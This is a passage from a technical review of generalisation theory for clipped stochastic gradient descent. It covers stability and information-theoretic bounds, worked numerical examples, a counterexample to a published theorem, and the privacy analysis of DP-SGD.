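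The bound (2cG/n)·Ση therefore holds for these models with per-example clipping. If the gap is measured in the new loss instead of the original, c can also replace the remaining G, because the new loss has no slope above c. This lowers the bound in the worked example to 0.02, but that figure describes performance on the Huber-like loss, which hardly penalises the large errors that clipping ignores.

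The result does not extend to batch clipping. Consider linear regression with two examples, both with the label 0 and with features (√2, 0) and (0, √18). Their average loss is ½(w₁² + 9w₂²), the quadratic on which clipped steps moved the runs apart. Clipping each example's gradient separately avoids this problem on the same data. For a neural network, even per-example clipping does not guarantee that the runs stay together, because the direction of an example's gradient changes as the parameters change.

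Weight decay makes the threshold matter more. If training uses decay of strength λ and clips only the gradient of the loss, then for generalised linear models and small enough learning rates, a shared step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ηλ. The distance never exceeds 2c/(λn), for any number of steps (own calculation). With λ = 0.01, n = 50,000 and G = 10, the bound on the gap is 0.4 without clipping and 0.04 with c = 1. Raising the learning rate within the allowed range doesn't change these bounds. However, a model that starts near zero can never get further than c/λ = 100 from zero, so a lower threshold also rules out some solutions.

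### Proofs that rely on rare clipping

For convex losses in general, Zeng and Lei (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods*, found a different route. They dropped the Lipschitz assumption and kept convexity and smoothness. Instead of the worst case over all replacements, they measured the typical distance between two runs, averaging over which example differs. Call the root-mean-square distance ε. For a smooth loss that is never negative, an earlier result that they use limits the expected gap to

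βε²/2 + ε·√(2β × training loss)

This bound uses the training loss in place of the Lipschitz constant G, because the slope of a nonnegative β-smooth loss at any point is at most √(2β × loss). When a model fits its data well, the loss is fairly flat around it, so a small change in the parameters changes the loss little. For example, if β = 1, the training loss is 0.5 and runs on datasets that differ in one example typically end 0.02 apart, the generalisation gap is at most about 0.02. With G = 10, the Lipschitz argument would give 0.2.

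To bound the distance for clipped SGD despite the expansion problem, Zeng and Lei proved that clipping changes the difference between two gradients only if at least one exceeds the threshold, and by no more than the size of the original difference. If gradients rarely exceed the threshold, clipping therefore adds little to the distance over a whole run.

The theorem therefore requires a high clipping threshold c. Suppose the average of ‖g‖^α over the training examples is at most K^α for some α between 1 and 2, so that K limits the typical gradient norm. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (K/c)^α of the examples have gradient norms above c. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires c to be about K·T^(1/(2α)) when the learning rate is near the largest value it allows. For α = 2 and 50,000 steps, this is about 15K, so clipping affects at most about 220 steps on average.

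Under these conditions, clipped SGD has the same stability bound as plain SGD, up to constants, because the two methods take almost the same steps. To combine stability with convergence, Zeng and Lei use an even higher threshold, of order K·T^(1/α). For α = 2 and 50,000 steps, this is about 224·K, and at most about one step is expected to be clipped in the whole run. Engineers often clip far more steps. In the language-model runs of Hübler and colleagues, the best threshold ended up clipping every step.

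With this choice, Zeng and Lei show that the population risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by an amount of order 1/√n, which is also the rate for plain SGD. Heavier tails don't change the rate in n, but they require more training steps. For n = 50,000, the number of steps is of order 50,000 if α = 2 and 11 million if α = 1.5.

*Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* extends the approach to problems in which training minimises the loss over some variables and maximises it over others. For example, adversarial training looks for model parameters that do well against the most damaging changes to the inputs. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the first group of variables and concave in the second, and assumes that the average squared gradient is bounded. Clipping again gives a stability bound of the same order as no clipping if the thresholds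 grow at least as fast as T^(1/4). For 50,000 steps, the thresholds would be about 15 times the typical gradient norm, as in Zeng and Lei's theorem for α = 2.

### Non-convex losses and the number of parameters

SGD is not guaranteed to find the global minimum of a general non-convex loss, so most theorems bound the size of the gradient at the points that training reaches. The aim is a small gradient of the population risk, which means that these points are nearly stationary for new data as well.

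Li and Liu (2023), in *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping*, avoided stability. They limited how far the gradient of the training loss can differ from that of the population risk anywhere in a ball around the starting point, and then showed that clipped training stays inside the ball. Their guarantee applies to a single run, with a failure probability δ that enters the bound only through log(1/δ). After a suitable number of steps T, the average squared gradient of the population risk is of order

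√(d/n)·log(1/δ)

where d is the number of parameters. Li and Liu proved the same order for a version with momentum, up to a logarithm, and a weaker one for AdaGrad. The approach has to cover every point in the ball, and this is why d appears.

For α = 2, the suitable number of steps is about n/d. A model with 1,000 parameters and 50,000 examples gets 50 steps and a bound of about 0.14, ignoring constants. For Lobanov and Koloskova's ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters and 50,000 images, the formula gives less than one step and a bound above 14. Li and Liu interpret the limit on the number of steps, T, as implicit regularisation, since longer training keeps lowering the training gradient but lets the gap between the training and population gradients grow. The theorem does not show that clipped SGD needs this limit less than plain SGD does.

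Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, removed the dependence on d with a stability argument that avoids the expansion problem altogether. If neither run ever draws the example that differs, the two end at exactly the same point. The chance that they do draw it within T steps is at most T/n. Even then, neither run can have moved further from the start than the path budget, so the two are at most 2c·Ση apart. The root-mean-square distance is therefore at most 2c·√(T/n)·Ση. Multiplying by the smoothness constant gives their limit on the typical difference between the two models' gradients:

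2βc·√(T/n)·Ση

The argument does not require the loss to be convex or Lipschitz. It also works for normalised SGD, whose steps have a fixed length, but not for plain SGD, whose steps can be arbitrarily long when the noise is heavy-tailed. Clipping makes this proof possible, but plain SGD may be just as stable for reasons the proof does not capture.

The bound is very loose because it assumes that drawing the differing example once can send the runs in opposite directions for the rest of training. With c = 1, η = 0.01 and 50,000 steps on 50,000 examples, it allows the runs to end 1,000 apart, whereas the recursion for non-expansive steps gave a bound of 0.02.

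Chen, Wei and colleagues have to stop training early to get a useful result, so they set the number of steps T in proportion to n^(1/3). For 50,000 examples, that is about 37 steps of one example each, ignoring constants. For α = 2, the expected population gradient is then of order n^(−1/12), so halving it requires 4,096 times as many examples.

The stability theorem is more useful for its method than for its rate, because training that uses each example once has a better bound. Li and Liu also proved that the average squared gradient norm of the training loss falls as T^(−1/2) when α = 2. If each step draws a new example from the source, the same kind of proof applies directly to the population risk. With T = n, the gradient norm then falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

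Its more lasting part may be the general link between stability and the gap under heavy tails. If changing one example typically changes the trained model's gradients by at most ε, the expected difference between the population gradient and the training gradient is at most

4ε + C·σ·n^(−(α−1)/α)

where σ is the scale of the noise and C is a constant between 1 and 3 that depends on α. The second term remains even for a perfectly stable method, since it reflects how slowly an average of heavy-tailed gradients settles down. For n = 50,000, the power of n is about 0.0045 if α = 2 and 0.027 if α = 1.5. Clipping during training doesn't reduce this term. Chen, Wei and colleagues do clip the noise, but only inside the proof, as a device for separating rare large values from the rest.

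### Reliability and larger data sets

The reliability guarantees for clipped SGD also tend to need a threshold that rises with the length of the run, which conflicts with the usual way of adding noise for privacy. Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues analyse clipped SGD with an arbitrary threshold in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*. An, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved faster convergence for clipped SGD when the noise is heavy-tailed and the loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth, in *Tight High-Probability Bounds for Nonconvex Heavy-Tailed Scenario under Weaker Assumptions*. Neither result bounds the generalisation gap.

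*From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that plain SGD can converge more slowly as the training set grows, and that clipping prevents this. A larger set is more likely to contain extreme examples, and their gradients can dominate training.

If the tail index is 1.5, the largest of n gradients is typically of order n^(2/3) and the variance within the training set is of order n^(1/3), so a data set 1,000 times larger has about 10 times the gradient variance (own rough calculation). More data should shrink the generalisation gap, but plain SGD may need so many more steps that the training loss is still high when training stops. Clipping helps by lowering that loss. The paper also derives new generalisation bounds, in which the gradients near the best solution are central. If those gradients are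 large for some examples, the clipping bias is largest for them, so a threshold low enough to speed up training can also shift the solution it reaches.

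## Information-theoretic bounds for bounded updates

An information-theoretic bound depends on how much the trained weights reveal about the training set as a whole, whereas a stability bound depends on how much one example can change the trained model. Fu and Zheng used the information-theoretic approach to bound the generalisation gap for every algorithm with bounded updates, without assuming that the loss is convex, smooth or Lipschitz.

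### Mutual information and the gap

The mutual information I(W; S) between the trained weights W and the training set S measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if training does not use the data. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, build on a theorem that Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017. It limits the size of the expected gap to

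√(2R² · I(W; S)/n)

The loss must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that for any fixed weights the loss on a random example has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with R = ½. Clipping does not help meet it, because clipping limits gradients, not losses.

The average loss on a fresh training set, which played no part in producing the weights, fluctuates around the population risk by about R/√n. The real training set differs only in that the weights depend on it, and the mutual information I measures how strongly. By a standard inequality, this dependence can shift the expected average loss by at most √(2I) times the size of those fluctuations, which gives the bound.

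For example, suppose an engineer has two finished models and uses 50,000 training examples only to pick the better one. The choice contains at most ln 2 (0.69) nats of information about the examples, so with R = ½ the expected gap is at most 0.0026. With 1,000 models to pick from, the limit is 0.0083. The weights of a model trained from scratch can contain far more information, and the bound falls below 1 only if they contain less than 2n nats, or two nats per training example (own calculation).

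### Why training without noise breaks the bound

The starting weights, the training set and the order of the batches determine the final weights of SGD. The order is random, but only finitely many orders are possible, so anyone who knows the starting weights and the training set can narrow the final weights down to a finite list. If the data vary continuously, the final weights range over a continuum for someone who doesn't know the training set, so the mutual information between the final weights and the training set is infinite.

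Infinite mutual information between a model's weights and its training set need not mean that the model generalises poorly. If a model has one weight, equal to the average of its training examples, the training set determines that weight to every decimal place. The mutual information can therefore be infinite, even though the loss hardly depends on the twentieth decimal place.

Theorists therefore imagine adding a little random noise ε to the weights W, with standard deviation σ for each parameter, to blur the decimals that don't matter. The noise exists only in the proof. The noisy weights W + ε contain a finite amount of information about the data, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives a useful bound on their generalisation gap. The proof then adds a penalty for the difference between this gap and that of the real weights.

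Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues applied this idea to SGD in 2021 with imagined noise at every step. Fu and Zheng add the noise only at the last step. It then doesn't build up over the run, and the proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm computes its steps, so it covers Adam as well as SGD.

### From bounded steps to a bound on the gap

Let U be the total displacement of the weights from their starting point. Fu and Zheng first show that the information is at most the uncertainty about U for someone who knows only the starting point, minus the uncertainty for someone who also knows the training set. The gap is therefore small if training moves the weights in much the same way whatever the training set.

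They measure uncertainty by differential entropy, a quantity that grows with the spread of a random vector. Let V be the variance of U, meaning its expected squared distance from its own average over all training sets and batch orders. Among vectors with a given variance, a normal one has the highest entropy, which limits the uncertainty about U + ε without the data. With the data, at least the uncertainty of the noise itself remains. Subtracting gives

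I ≤ (d/2) · ln(1 + V/(dσ²)) ≤ V/(2σ²)

The number of parameters d cancels in the last step, because ln(1 + x) is at most x. Putting this into Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives

gap ≤ R√V/(σ√n) + Δσ

where Δσ is the penalty for the imagined noise.

The limit L on each step direction enters through V. Fu and Zheng split the variance of the displacement into the variances of the single steps and the covariances between steps, and they bound each part. Their result simplifies to V ≤ L²(Ση)² + 3L²Ση². A one-line argument gives a slightly better limit (own calculation). No run travels further than L·Ση from its start, and the average squared distance from the mean is never larger than the average squared distance from any other fixed point, including the start, so

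V ≤ L²(Ση)²

For T equal steps, the improvement is only a factor of 1 + 3/T. But the shorter argument makes it clear that the theorem depends on the training run only through the greatest distance the parameters could travel, which for clipped SGD is the path budget.

### The flatness penalty and the n^(−1/3) rate

The penalty Δσ is the amount by which the imagined noise changes the gap. For small σ, Fu and Zheng approximate it by

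Δσ ≈ ½σ²τ

τ is the difference between two sums of the loss's curvatures in all d directions at the final weights, one computed on new data and the other on the training data. If the loss is flat around the solution on both, τ is small.

More noise hides the training data better but raises the penalty. The best σ balances the two and gives

gap ≤ (3/2) · (R² τ (L·Ση)²/n)^(1/3)

This gives Fu and Zheng's n^(−1/3) rate, so eight times as much data halves the bound if everything else in the formula stays the same.

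With R = ½, n = 50,000, τ = 100 and a path budget of 1, the bound is 0.12. Halving the clipping threshold multiplies the bound by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, which lowers it to 0.075, but only if the learning rates and the number of steps stay fixed. The run in the stability example, with 50,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and c = 1, has a path budget of 500, which gives a bound of 7.5, too large to be useful (own calculation).

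The path budget is a crude limit on V because it allows for training sets that send the weights in opposite directions for the whole run. Fu and Zheng note in an appendix that stability also limits V, which is at most about n times the effect of replacing one example. More precisely, the Efron–Stein inequality shows that, for a fixed batch order, V is at most n/2 times the average squared distance between runs that differ in one example. If steps on shared examples never push the runs apart, as with per-example clipping in generalised linear models, that average is at most 0.0008 in this worked example. V is then at most 20 instead of 250,000, and the bound falls from 7.5 to 0.32 (own calculation). Most of the looseness comes from ignoring how the steps relate to one another.

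### What has to stay fixed as the data grow

Fu and Zheng obtain the n^(−1/3) rate by holding the path budget, the learning rate times the number of steps, constant as n grows. Few people train this way. With one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate, the path budget grows in proportion to n and the bound grows as n^(1/3) (own calculation). Keeping the budget constant would require halving the learning rate whenever the data set doubles, so the limit on how far the model can move from its starting point would stay the same however much data it sees. Fu and Zheng also treat learning rates that fall as 1/t, for which the path budget grows only like log n and the rate worsens only by a logarithmic factor.

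The bound also depends on the curvature term τ, which can grow in proportion to d if all the curvatures are as large as the smoothness constant permits. In a model whose size grows with its data, this cancels the benefit of a larger n, and Fu and Zheng acknowledge that the bound then doesn't shrink. They argue that τ is smaller in real networks because most of their curvatures are close to zero.

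Among other evidence, they cite a finding that SGD can settle only where the sum of the curvatures is below a limit proportional to 1/η, whatever the number of parameters. But if η times T stays constant while T grows in proportion to n, this limit also grows in proportion to n, and the bound again stays constant (own calculation). The rate still holds if the number of steps doesn't grow with the data, or if the algorithm keeps the curvature low in some other way. Fu and Zheng mention sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small harmful changes to the weights, as a candidate.

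For Adam without update clipping, L² grows in proportion to d, so if d grows as fast as n, the bound doesn't improve with more data, even when Ση and τ are constant.

### The faster rate and its hidden condition

Fu and Zheng also give a bound without any imagined noise or flatness penalty:

gap ≤ R√(2πeV/n)

If V is constant, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2). It applies to what they call high-randomness algorithms, for which the entropy of U, conditional on the starting weights and the training set, is at least zero. They suggest that small batches or added noise can provide enough randomness.

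Small batches cannot satisfy the condition, which requires noise that varies continuously. The entropy of a continuous vector falls towards minus infinity as its values concentrate on fewer points. SGD has only finitely many batch orders, so its entropy given the data is minus infinity, however small the batches are.

Even with such noise, the condition undoes the result for large models (own calculation). Knowing the training set can't raise the entropy, and the entropy of a d-dimensional vector with variance V is at most (d/2)·ln(2πeV/d). This is non-negative only if V is at least d/(2πe), or about d/17. Putting that value into the bound gives at least

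R√(d/n)

If d grows in proportion to n, R√(d/n) doesn't shrink, yet Fu and Zheng's summary lists a rate of n^(−1/2) for that case. For a network with 11 million parameters trained on 50,000 examples, R√(d/n) is 7.4 when R = ½.

The condition also affects Fu and Zheng's comparison with stability bounds. For learning rates of 1/t and a number of steps proportional to n, the non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues shrinks as n^(−1/(β+1)), where β is the smoothness constant. Because the stability results are for batches of one example, Fu and Zheng compare this bound with their high-randomness rate and conclude that theirs is better for β > 1. Plain SGD gets only the n^(−1/3) rate, which is better than the stability bound for β > 2 (ignoring logarithms, and if τ stays bounded). Fu and Zheng's assumptions are still weaker, because they don't require the loss to be Lipschitz.

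### A comparison with language models

Fu and Zheng see support for their theory in experiments on how the test loss of language models falls with more training data. They take exponents from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). The last column of the table was calculated for this report.

| Quantity | Rate | Effect of doubling the data |
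|---|---|---|
| Test loss, Kaplan and colleagues | n^(−0.103) | −7% |
| Test loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | n^(−0.28) | −18% |
| Test loss, Muennighoff and colleagues | n^(−0.353) | −22% |
| Bound on the gap, imagined noise | n^(−1/3) | −21% |
| Bound on the gap, high randomness | n^(−1/2) | −29% |

Two of the three measured exponents are close to 1/3, but they describe the test loss, not the generalisation gap. Fu and Zheng acknowledge that the gap determines the rate of the test loss only if the training loss is negligible or falls at least as fast as the gap. That is unlikely here. They note that these models see each text only once, so the loss on each new batch is already a test loss. A model trained on a text once among billions of others has had little chance to memorise it, so its loss on that text is probably only slightly lower than on new text. In that case nearly all of the test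 loss is training loss, and the exponents describe how well larger models fit language, with hardly any bearing on the gap.

The experiments also don't meet the theory's conditions, because nothing kept the path budget constant as the data grew. The n^(−1/3) bound is only an upper limit, so a gap that shrank as 1/n would satisfy it equally well. The agreement is most likely a coincidence.

### Gradient dispersion along the training path

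Wang and Mao's bound uses measurements from the training run, where Fu and Zheng's uses only the longest possible step. They imagine noise at every step, as Neu and colleagues did, and track the gradient dispersion. This is the expected squared distance between a mini-batch gradient and the average gradient, where the average is over new examples and over the weights that training might have reached. If qₜ is the dispersion at step t, their bound with the best choice of noise is

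gap ≤ (3/2) · (R² τ T · Σηₜ²qₜ/n)^(1/3)

Here τ is the sum of the curvatures, not a difference. The formula assumes that random noise in the weights doesn't lower the population risk on average, which is reasonable near a minimum. Wang and Mao call the part with the dispersions the trajectory term and the part with the curvature the flatness term.

Clipping limits the trajectory term directly. A variant of Wang and Mao's theorem uses the average squared gradient norm instead of the dispersion, and clipping keeps that average at or below c². With a constant learning rate, T·Ση²c² is the square of the path budget, so the formula matches the one derived from Fu and Zheng's theorem (own calculation). In the worst case, then, the bound is the same whether the imagined noise enters at every step or only at the end. Wang and Mao's version is tighter when the measured dispersion is well below c²,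 as it will be whenever training rarely reaches the threshold.

To test the bound, Wang and Mao trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the share of randomly assigned labels. The estimated bound rose and fell with the true generalisation gap, and both shrank as the networks got wider. Bounds that count parameters cannot explain this decrease. However, the figures for the bound are estimates that rely on choices such as taking R to be half the range of the losses seen during training. The experiment therefore supports using the bound to predict trends in the gap, but it doesn't verify the bound's numerical value.

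They also found that changing the learning rate moved the trajectory term and the flatness term in opposite directions. Shortening the steps can therefore fail to lower the bound, because training may end at a more sharply curved point. Lowering the clipping threshold to shrink the trajectory term carries the same risk.

### The three phases of dispersion and dynamic clipping

When some labels were random, the dispersion fell, rose and fell again over the epochs. During the first fall, training and test accuracy improved together and the gap between them stayed small. As the dispersion rose, the gap widened, and the networks were mostly memorising wrong labels. During the final fall, the networks finished fitting the training set, and test accuracy reached its lowest point.

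A likely reason is that correctly labelled examples share patterns, so their gradients agree early on and shrink once the network has learned those patterns. The mislabelled examples then contribute most of the remaining gradient, each in its own direction. Once the network has memorised them, their gradients vanish too.

This led Wang and Mao to try clipping as a way to stop memorisation. In their dynamic gradient clipping, clipping begins when the average gradient norm of an epoch exceeds that of the epoch before. The algorithm then keeps track of the smallest gradient norm so far. If a new gradient is longer than this record, it rescales the gradient to one tenth of the record, and otherwise the new norm becomes the record. (Their main text describes a comparison with the norm K steps earlier instead.)

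On MNIST with 20% random labels, the clipped network kept a test accuracy of about 80%, while the unclipped network's accuracy declined as it memorised the labels. Wang and Mao randomised 20% of the test labels too, so a perfect classifier would score about 82%, counting the random labels that happen to be right. A score of 80% therefore means that the network recognised about 97.5% of the digits (own calculation). Clipping nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, and in this case it also improved test accuracy.

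It is less clear that clipping is responsible for the result. If the smallest norm so far is 0.5 and the current gradient has norm 2, the rule shrinks the gradient to norm 0.05, which makes the step 40 times shorter. Training almost stops at the point where memorisation begins, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule does anything more than ending the run there would.

On clean data, dynamic clipping brought no significant improvement. AlexNet's dispersion still rose and fell a second time on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, but test accuracy didn't drop during the rise. Wang and Mao conjecture that memorising wrong labels harms performance on new data and memorising correct ones does not, which would explain why clipping didn't help here.

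They had more success on clean data with the flatness term. They trained networks on a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss at randomly perturbed weights, which favours flat solutions. A VGG16 image classifier trained this way reached 75.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.2% for ordinary training in an earlier paper's runs.

### Two bounds written for clipped SGD

*Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* applies the idea of imagined noise to clipped SGD specifically. Like Fu and Zheng, it perturbs the real weights only once, so that the noise doesn't accumulate, but it tracks the information step by step, as Wang and Mao do. For sub-Gaussian losses its limit on the gap is a flatness penalty plus

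R · √((d/n) · Σ ln(1 + c²ηₜ²/σₜ²))

where σₜ is the size of the noise at step t. For bounded losses it gives a similar limit that shrinks as 1/n, apart from the flatness penalty. Neither result assumes anything about the gradients before clipping.

The proof of this bound mistakenly treats the noise from the previous step as independent of the training data given the noisy weights. Subtracting the noise from the noisy weights gives the real weights, which depend on the data, so the independence fails. If the bound were correct, it would be a large improvement, because for small steps the sum is about T·c²η²/σ², whereas the square of the path budget gives T²c²η²/σ². The factor d is avoidable, since the paper's general theorem divides by d inside the logarithm.

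A small example shows that the theorem fails too (own calculation). Take one parameter w that starts at 0 and a single training example x, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss is x·w, except that it stops changing once w is beyond 5 or −5. Use a learning rate of 0.005, a threshold of 1, noise of size 1 and 100 steps. Training moves w to −0.5x, where the training loss is −0.5. A new example is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the population risk is 0 and the gap is 0.5. Since R = 5 here, the theorem's limit is

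5 · √(100 · ln(1 + 0.005²)) ≈ 0.25

The flatness penalty adds almost nothing because the loss is linear over nearly the whole range the noise can reach. Fu and Zheng's formula gives a valid but loose bound of 2.5.

The failure also occurs with more than one training example. With n examples, full-batch gradients and a small enough learning rate, the gap exceeds the limit after more than 25n steps. The proof of the bound for bounded losses contains the same mistake, and that bound fails in the same way. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, the gap in the one-parameter example is still 0.5, but that bound is at most 0.22.

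The paper also reports that clipping at a norm of 5 reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10. This is an experimental result that doesn't depend on the theorems, and they can't explain it.

### How far imagined noise can go

Even when correct, information-theoretic proofs that use imagined noise can't match the best stability bounds for convex losses. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems on which the generalisation gap of gradient descent shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples, while the information bound stays above a fixed constant for every amount of imagined noise. This holds even when the noise is chosen using the problem and the data distribution, which practitioners don't know.

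In this construction, each example is a list of d random bits, and d is so large that some positions contain a zero in every training example. With n = 10 there are 153,600 positions, and about 150 of them are zero throughout. The loss has a quadratic part that holds a parameter near zero if any training example has a 1 in its position. It does not hold the parameters of the all-zero positions, so gradient descent moves each of them one step away from the start. The final weights therefore reveal which positions are all-zero. Someone with a list of candidate examples could pick out the training examples, because only those have a zero at every one of these positions.

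Noise can hide the marks only if it is about as large as they are, which is about 0.014 for n = 10. Noise of that size in each of the 153,600 parameters has a total length of about 5.5 (own calculation), but the weights must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin. The noise therefore pushes the weights to the edge of the allowed region and raises the loss by a constant amount, and more noise would raise it too much.

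Clipping doesn't change this, because the loss in the construction is 4-Lipschitz. Clipping at c = 4 therefore leaves every step as it was, and gradient descent already has bounded updates with L = 4. Fu and Zheng accept that their bound shares the limitation, and they attribute it partly to information-theoretic proofs not using convexity directly.

The theorem does not strictly cover Fu and Zheng's formula, because Haghifam and colleagues measure the penalty by how much the noise changes the loss, while Fu and Zheng's Δσ is the change in the gap. With enormous noise, the noisy weights reveal nothing about the data and have no gap, so Δσ becomes equal to the gap of the real weights, and the bound shows only that the gap is no larger than itself. Haghifam and colleagues point out this circularity and define their penalty to avoid it. To get a useful bound from Fu and Zheng's formula, one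 has to limit Δσ separately, for example through the curvature, and the difficulty returns at that step.

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) credits Haghifam and colleagues with the first such limits for gradient descent, and examines whether bounds of this type must depend on the number of parameters. It also cites a result from classification that any method that can learn simple cut-off rules, such as "answer yes if the number exceeds some value", must reveal an unbounded amount of information about its training set, although such rules are among the easiest to learn.

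These are worst cases, and a neural network trained on real data may behave better. Haghifam and colleagues still think their results cast doubt on using imagined Gaussian noise to study SGD in deep learning. They contrast this approach with training that actually adds noise at every step, for which information-theoretic bounds have given informative values on standard image-classification tasks.

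## Clipping combined with added noise

Some training methods add random noise to the weights at every step, rather than only assuming it in a proof. Clipping the step length then limits how much each step can reveal about the training data. Generalisation proofs for these methods also need no flatness penalty, because the noisy weights are the trained model.

### What one noisy step can reveal

Pensia and colleagues studied updates of the form

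wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηₜFₜ + ξₜ

where the step direction Fₜ, such as a clipped gradient, comes from a batch Zₜ and has norm at most L. The noise ξₜ is normal, with standard deviation σₜ in each of the d parameters. As in the previous section, the aim is to limit the mutual information I between the trained weights and the training set.

A bound on how much information the sequence of weights contains about the data also applies to anything computed from that sequence, including a model that averages the weights from many steps. This information is a sum of one term per step. If the choice of batches doesn't depend on the weights, the term for step t is the information wₜ gives about Zₜ when wₜ₋₁ is already known.

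That term is a difference between two entropies. For someone who knows the batch, only the noise is uncertain, and its entropy is (d/2)·ln(2πeσₜ²). For someone who doesn't, the change in the weights has an average squared length of at most ηₜ²L² + dσₜ². A normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given squared length, so the entropy is at most (d/2)·ln(2πe(ηₜ²L² + dσₜ²)/d). Subtracting gives

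(d/2)·ln(1 + ηₜ²L²/(dσₜ²)) ≤ ηₜ²L²/(2σₜ²)

Adding up the steps and using Xu and Raginsky's theorem, gap ≤ √(2R²I/n), gives

gap ≤ √((R²/n)·Σ ηₜ²L²/σₜ²)

The proof uses the limit L only to bound the average squared step length. A limit on the root-mean-square step length would therefore be enough, and an occasional long step would do little harm. Clipping is useful because it guarantees such a limit before training starts, whatever the data. The proof doesn't assume the loss is convex or smooth.

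The sum contains the squares of individual steps, whereas Fu and Zheng's bound contains the square of the whole path budget. The faulty theorem for clipped SGD in the previous section relied on imagined noise for a similar improvement. The improvement is valid here because each step actually starts from the noisy weights.

The bound is only 0.008 for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise with variance σₜ² = ηₜ, when ηₜ = 1/t, L = 1, R = ½ and training runs for 50,000 steps on 50,000 examples. But with these settings the data can move the weights by at most 11.4 in total, while in a model with a million parameters the noise moves them by about 3,400 (own calculation), so the generalisation gap is small because the model learns almost nothing.

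### A version that holds with high probability

Pensia and colleagues' bound limits the average gap, and a single run can do worse. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, replaced mutual information with maximal leakage, which measures how much seeing the weights can improve anyone's chance of guessing any fact about the training set. If the leakage is ℒ, the probability that the gap exceeds u is at most

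2·exp(ℒ − nu²/(2R²))

For n = 50,000, R = ½ and u = 0.05, the subtracted term is 250, so the failure probability is tiny if ℒ is well below 250.

For Gaussian noise, the bound on leakage from Issa and colleagues grows with the number of parameters d, although they state that it goes to zero. Each step adds about √d·ηL/σ to the bound (own calculation). With a million parameters and ηL/σ = 0.01, each step adds about 10, and the bound gives no guarantee after 25 steps. The mutual-information bound for the same step is 0.00005. The two differ so much because leakage depends on the worst case over all possible batches.

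Their analysis also suggests matching the noise to the clipping rule. If clipping limits each entry of the gradient separately, uniform noise gives a smaller upper bound on the leakage than Gaussian noise.

### DP-SGD and the threshold that cancels

The main practical use of clipping with noise is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gave the version that most later work uses. At each step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to norm c, averages the clipped gradients, and adds noise with standard deviation

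m·c/B

to each entry of the average. Here B is the batch size and m, the noise multiplier, sets the strength of the privacy.

Per-example clipping limits one example's contribution to the average to c/B, and the noise is proportional to c so that it can hide a contribution of that size. Clipping only after averaging would let one example change the average by far more than the noise can hide, although *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* notes that this usually suffices when privacy is not a concern. Computing a separate gradient for each example is still the slowest part of the method, according to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

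DP-SGD fits Pensia and colleagues' assumptions with L = c and σₜ = ηmc/B. Each term of their sum is then

η²c² / (ηmc/B)² = B²/m²

The threshold cancels, and so does the learning rate. Lowering c shortens the steps, but it shrinks the noise by the same factor, so a step reveals as much as before. Only the noise multiplier, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the training set remain:

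gap ≤ R·B·√T/(m√n)

For a data set of 60,000 examples, a batch size of 256, a noise multiplier of 1.1, ten epochs (about 2,344 steps) and a loss between 0 and 1, R is ½ and the bound is about 23 (own calculation). The bound is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1.

More data doesn't tighten the bound, because for K epochs T is Kn/B and the bound simplifies to R√(KB)/m, which doesn't depend on n. In this example, the noise multiplier would have to be above 25 to bring the bound below 1.

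The bound is so loose because it compares the noise with the gradient of the whole batch, but the noise only has to hide one example. The relevant comparison is between one example's maximum contribution, c/B, and the noise scale, mc/B.

### Privacy as a form of stability

A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible trained models,

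P(model from S is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(model from S′ is in O) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that nobody can reliably tell from the model whether a particular example was in the training set. The guarantee is called pure if δ = 0.

Differential privacy is a stability condition much like that of Hardt and colleagues, but it limits the change in the probability of every outcome, not just the change in the loss. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) renamed it "max-KL stability" and pointed out that it is desirable even when privacy doesn't matter. They were studying how analysts who keep reusing one data set eventually find patterns that exist only in that data set.

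For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the probability that the loss exceeds u, integrated over u from 0 to 1. Differential privacy limits how much each of these probabilities can change when one example is replaced, so the expected loss on any example changes by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The swapping argument from the section on stability then gives the same limit for the expected generalisation gap. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe this result as folklore and prove a stronger one for single runs. By that stronger result, with pure privacy (δ = 0) at ε = 0.05 and at least 7,200 examples, the gap exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at most 1%.

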